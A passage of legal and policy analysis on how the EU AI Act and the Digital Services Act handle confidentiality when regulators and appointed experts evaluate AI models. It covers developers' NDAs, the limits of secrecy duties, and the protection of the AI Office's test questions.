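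An appointed expert would probably still sign a contract with the Commission, and that contract could specify the duty of confidentiality and the penalties for breaching it. The company under examination would not be a party to the contract, so it could not insist on a veto over the findings.

Article 78 also leaves authorities free to issue warnings, so a developer could not rely on it to stop the Commission from telling other governments about a dangerous model. The DSA similarly limits confidentiality in the yearly audits that the largest platforms must pay for. Article 37 requires auditors to keep what they learn confidential, even after the audit ends, but states that this must not interfere with the audit itself or with the law's rules on transparency and enforcement. OpenAI's published NDA terms contain no similar limit.

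These laws have weaknesses too. A legal duty of secrecy, like a contract, punishes a leak only after it has happened, and the KPMG case showed that a regulator's own staff can leak. A developer may reasonably worry about sending source code to a public authority that hostile governments would like to hack. The AI Office also cannot use its power to evaluate for routine audits, because it must first meet one of the two conditions in Article 92 and consult a board of national representatives.

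Article 78 mainly protects information that authorities obtain from others. It does not clearly stop a developer from keeping the AI Office's test questions when they are sent through the developer's ordinary interface. The Commission might be able to solve this with its power to demand access by other technical means, for example by asking the developer to load the model into an enclave on a neutral company's servers. The developer would need a better reason to refuse than in a voluntary audit.
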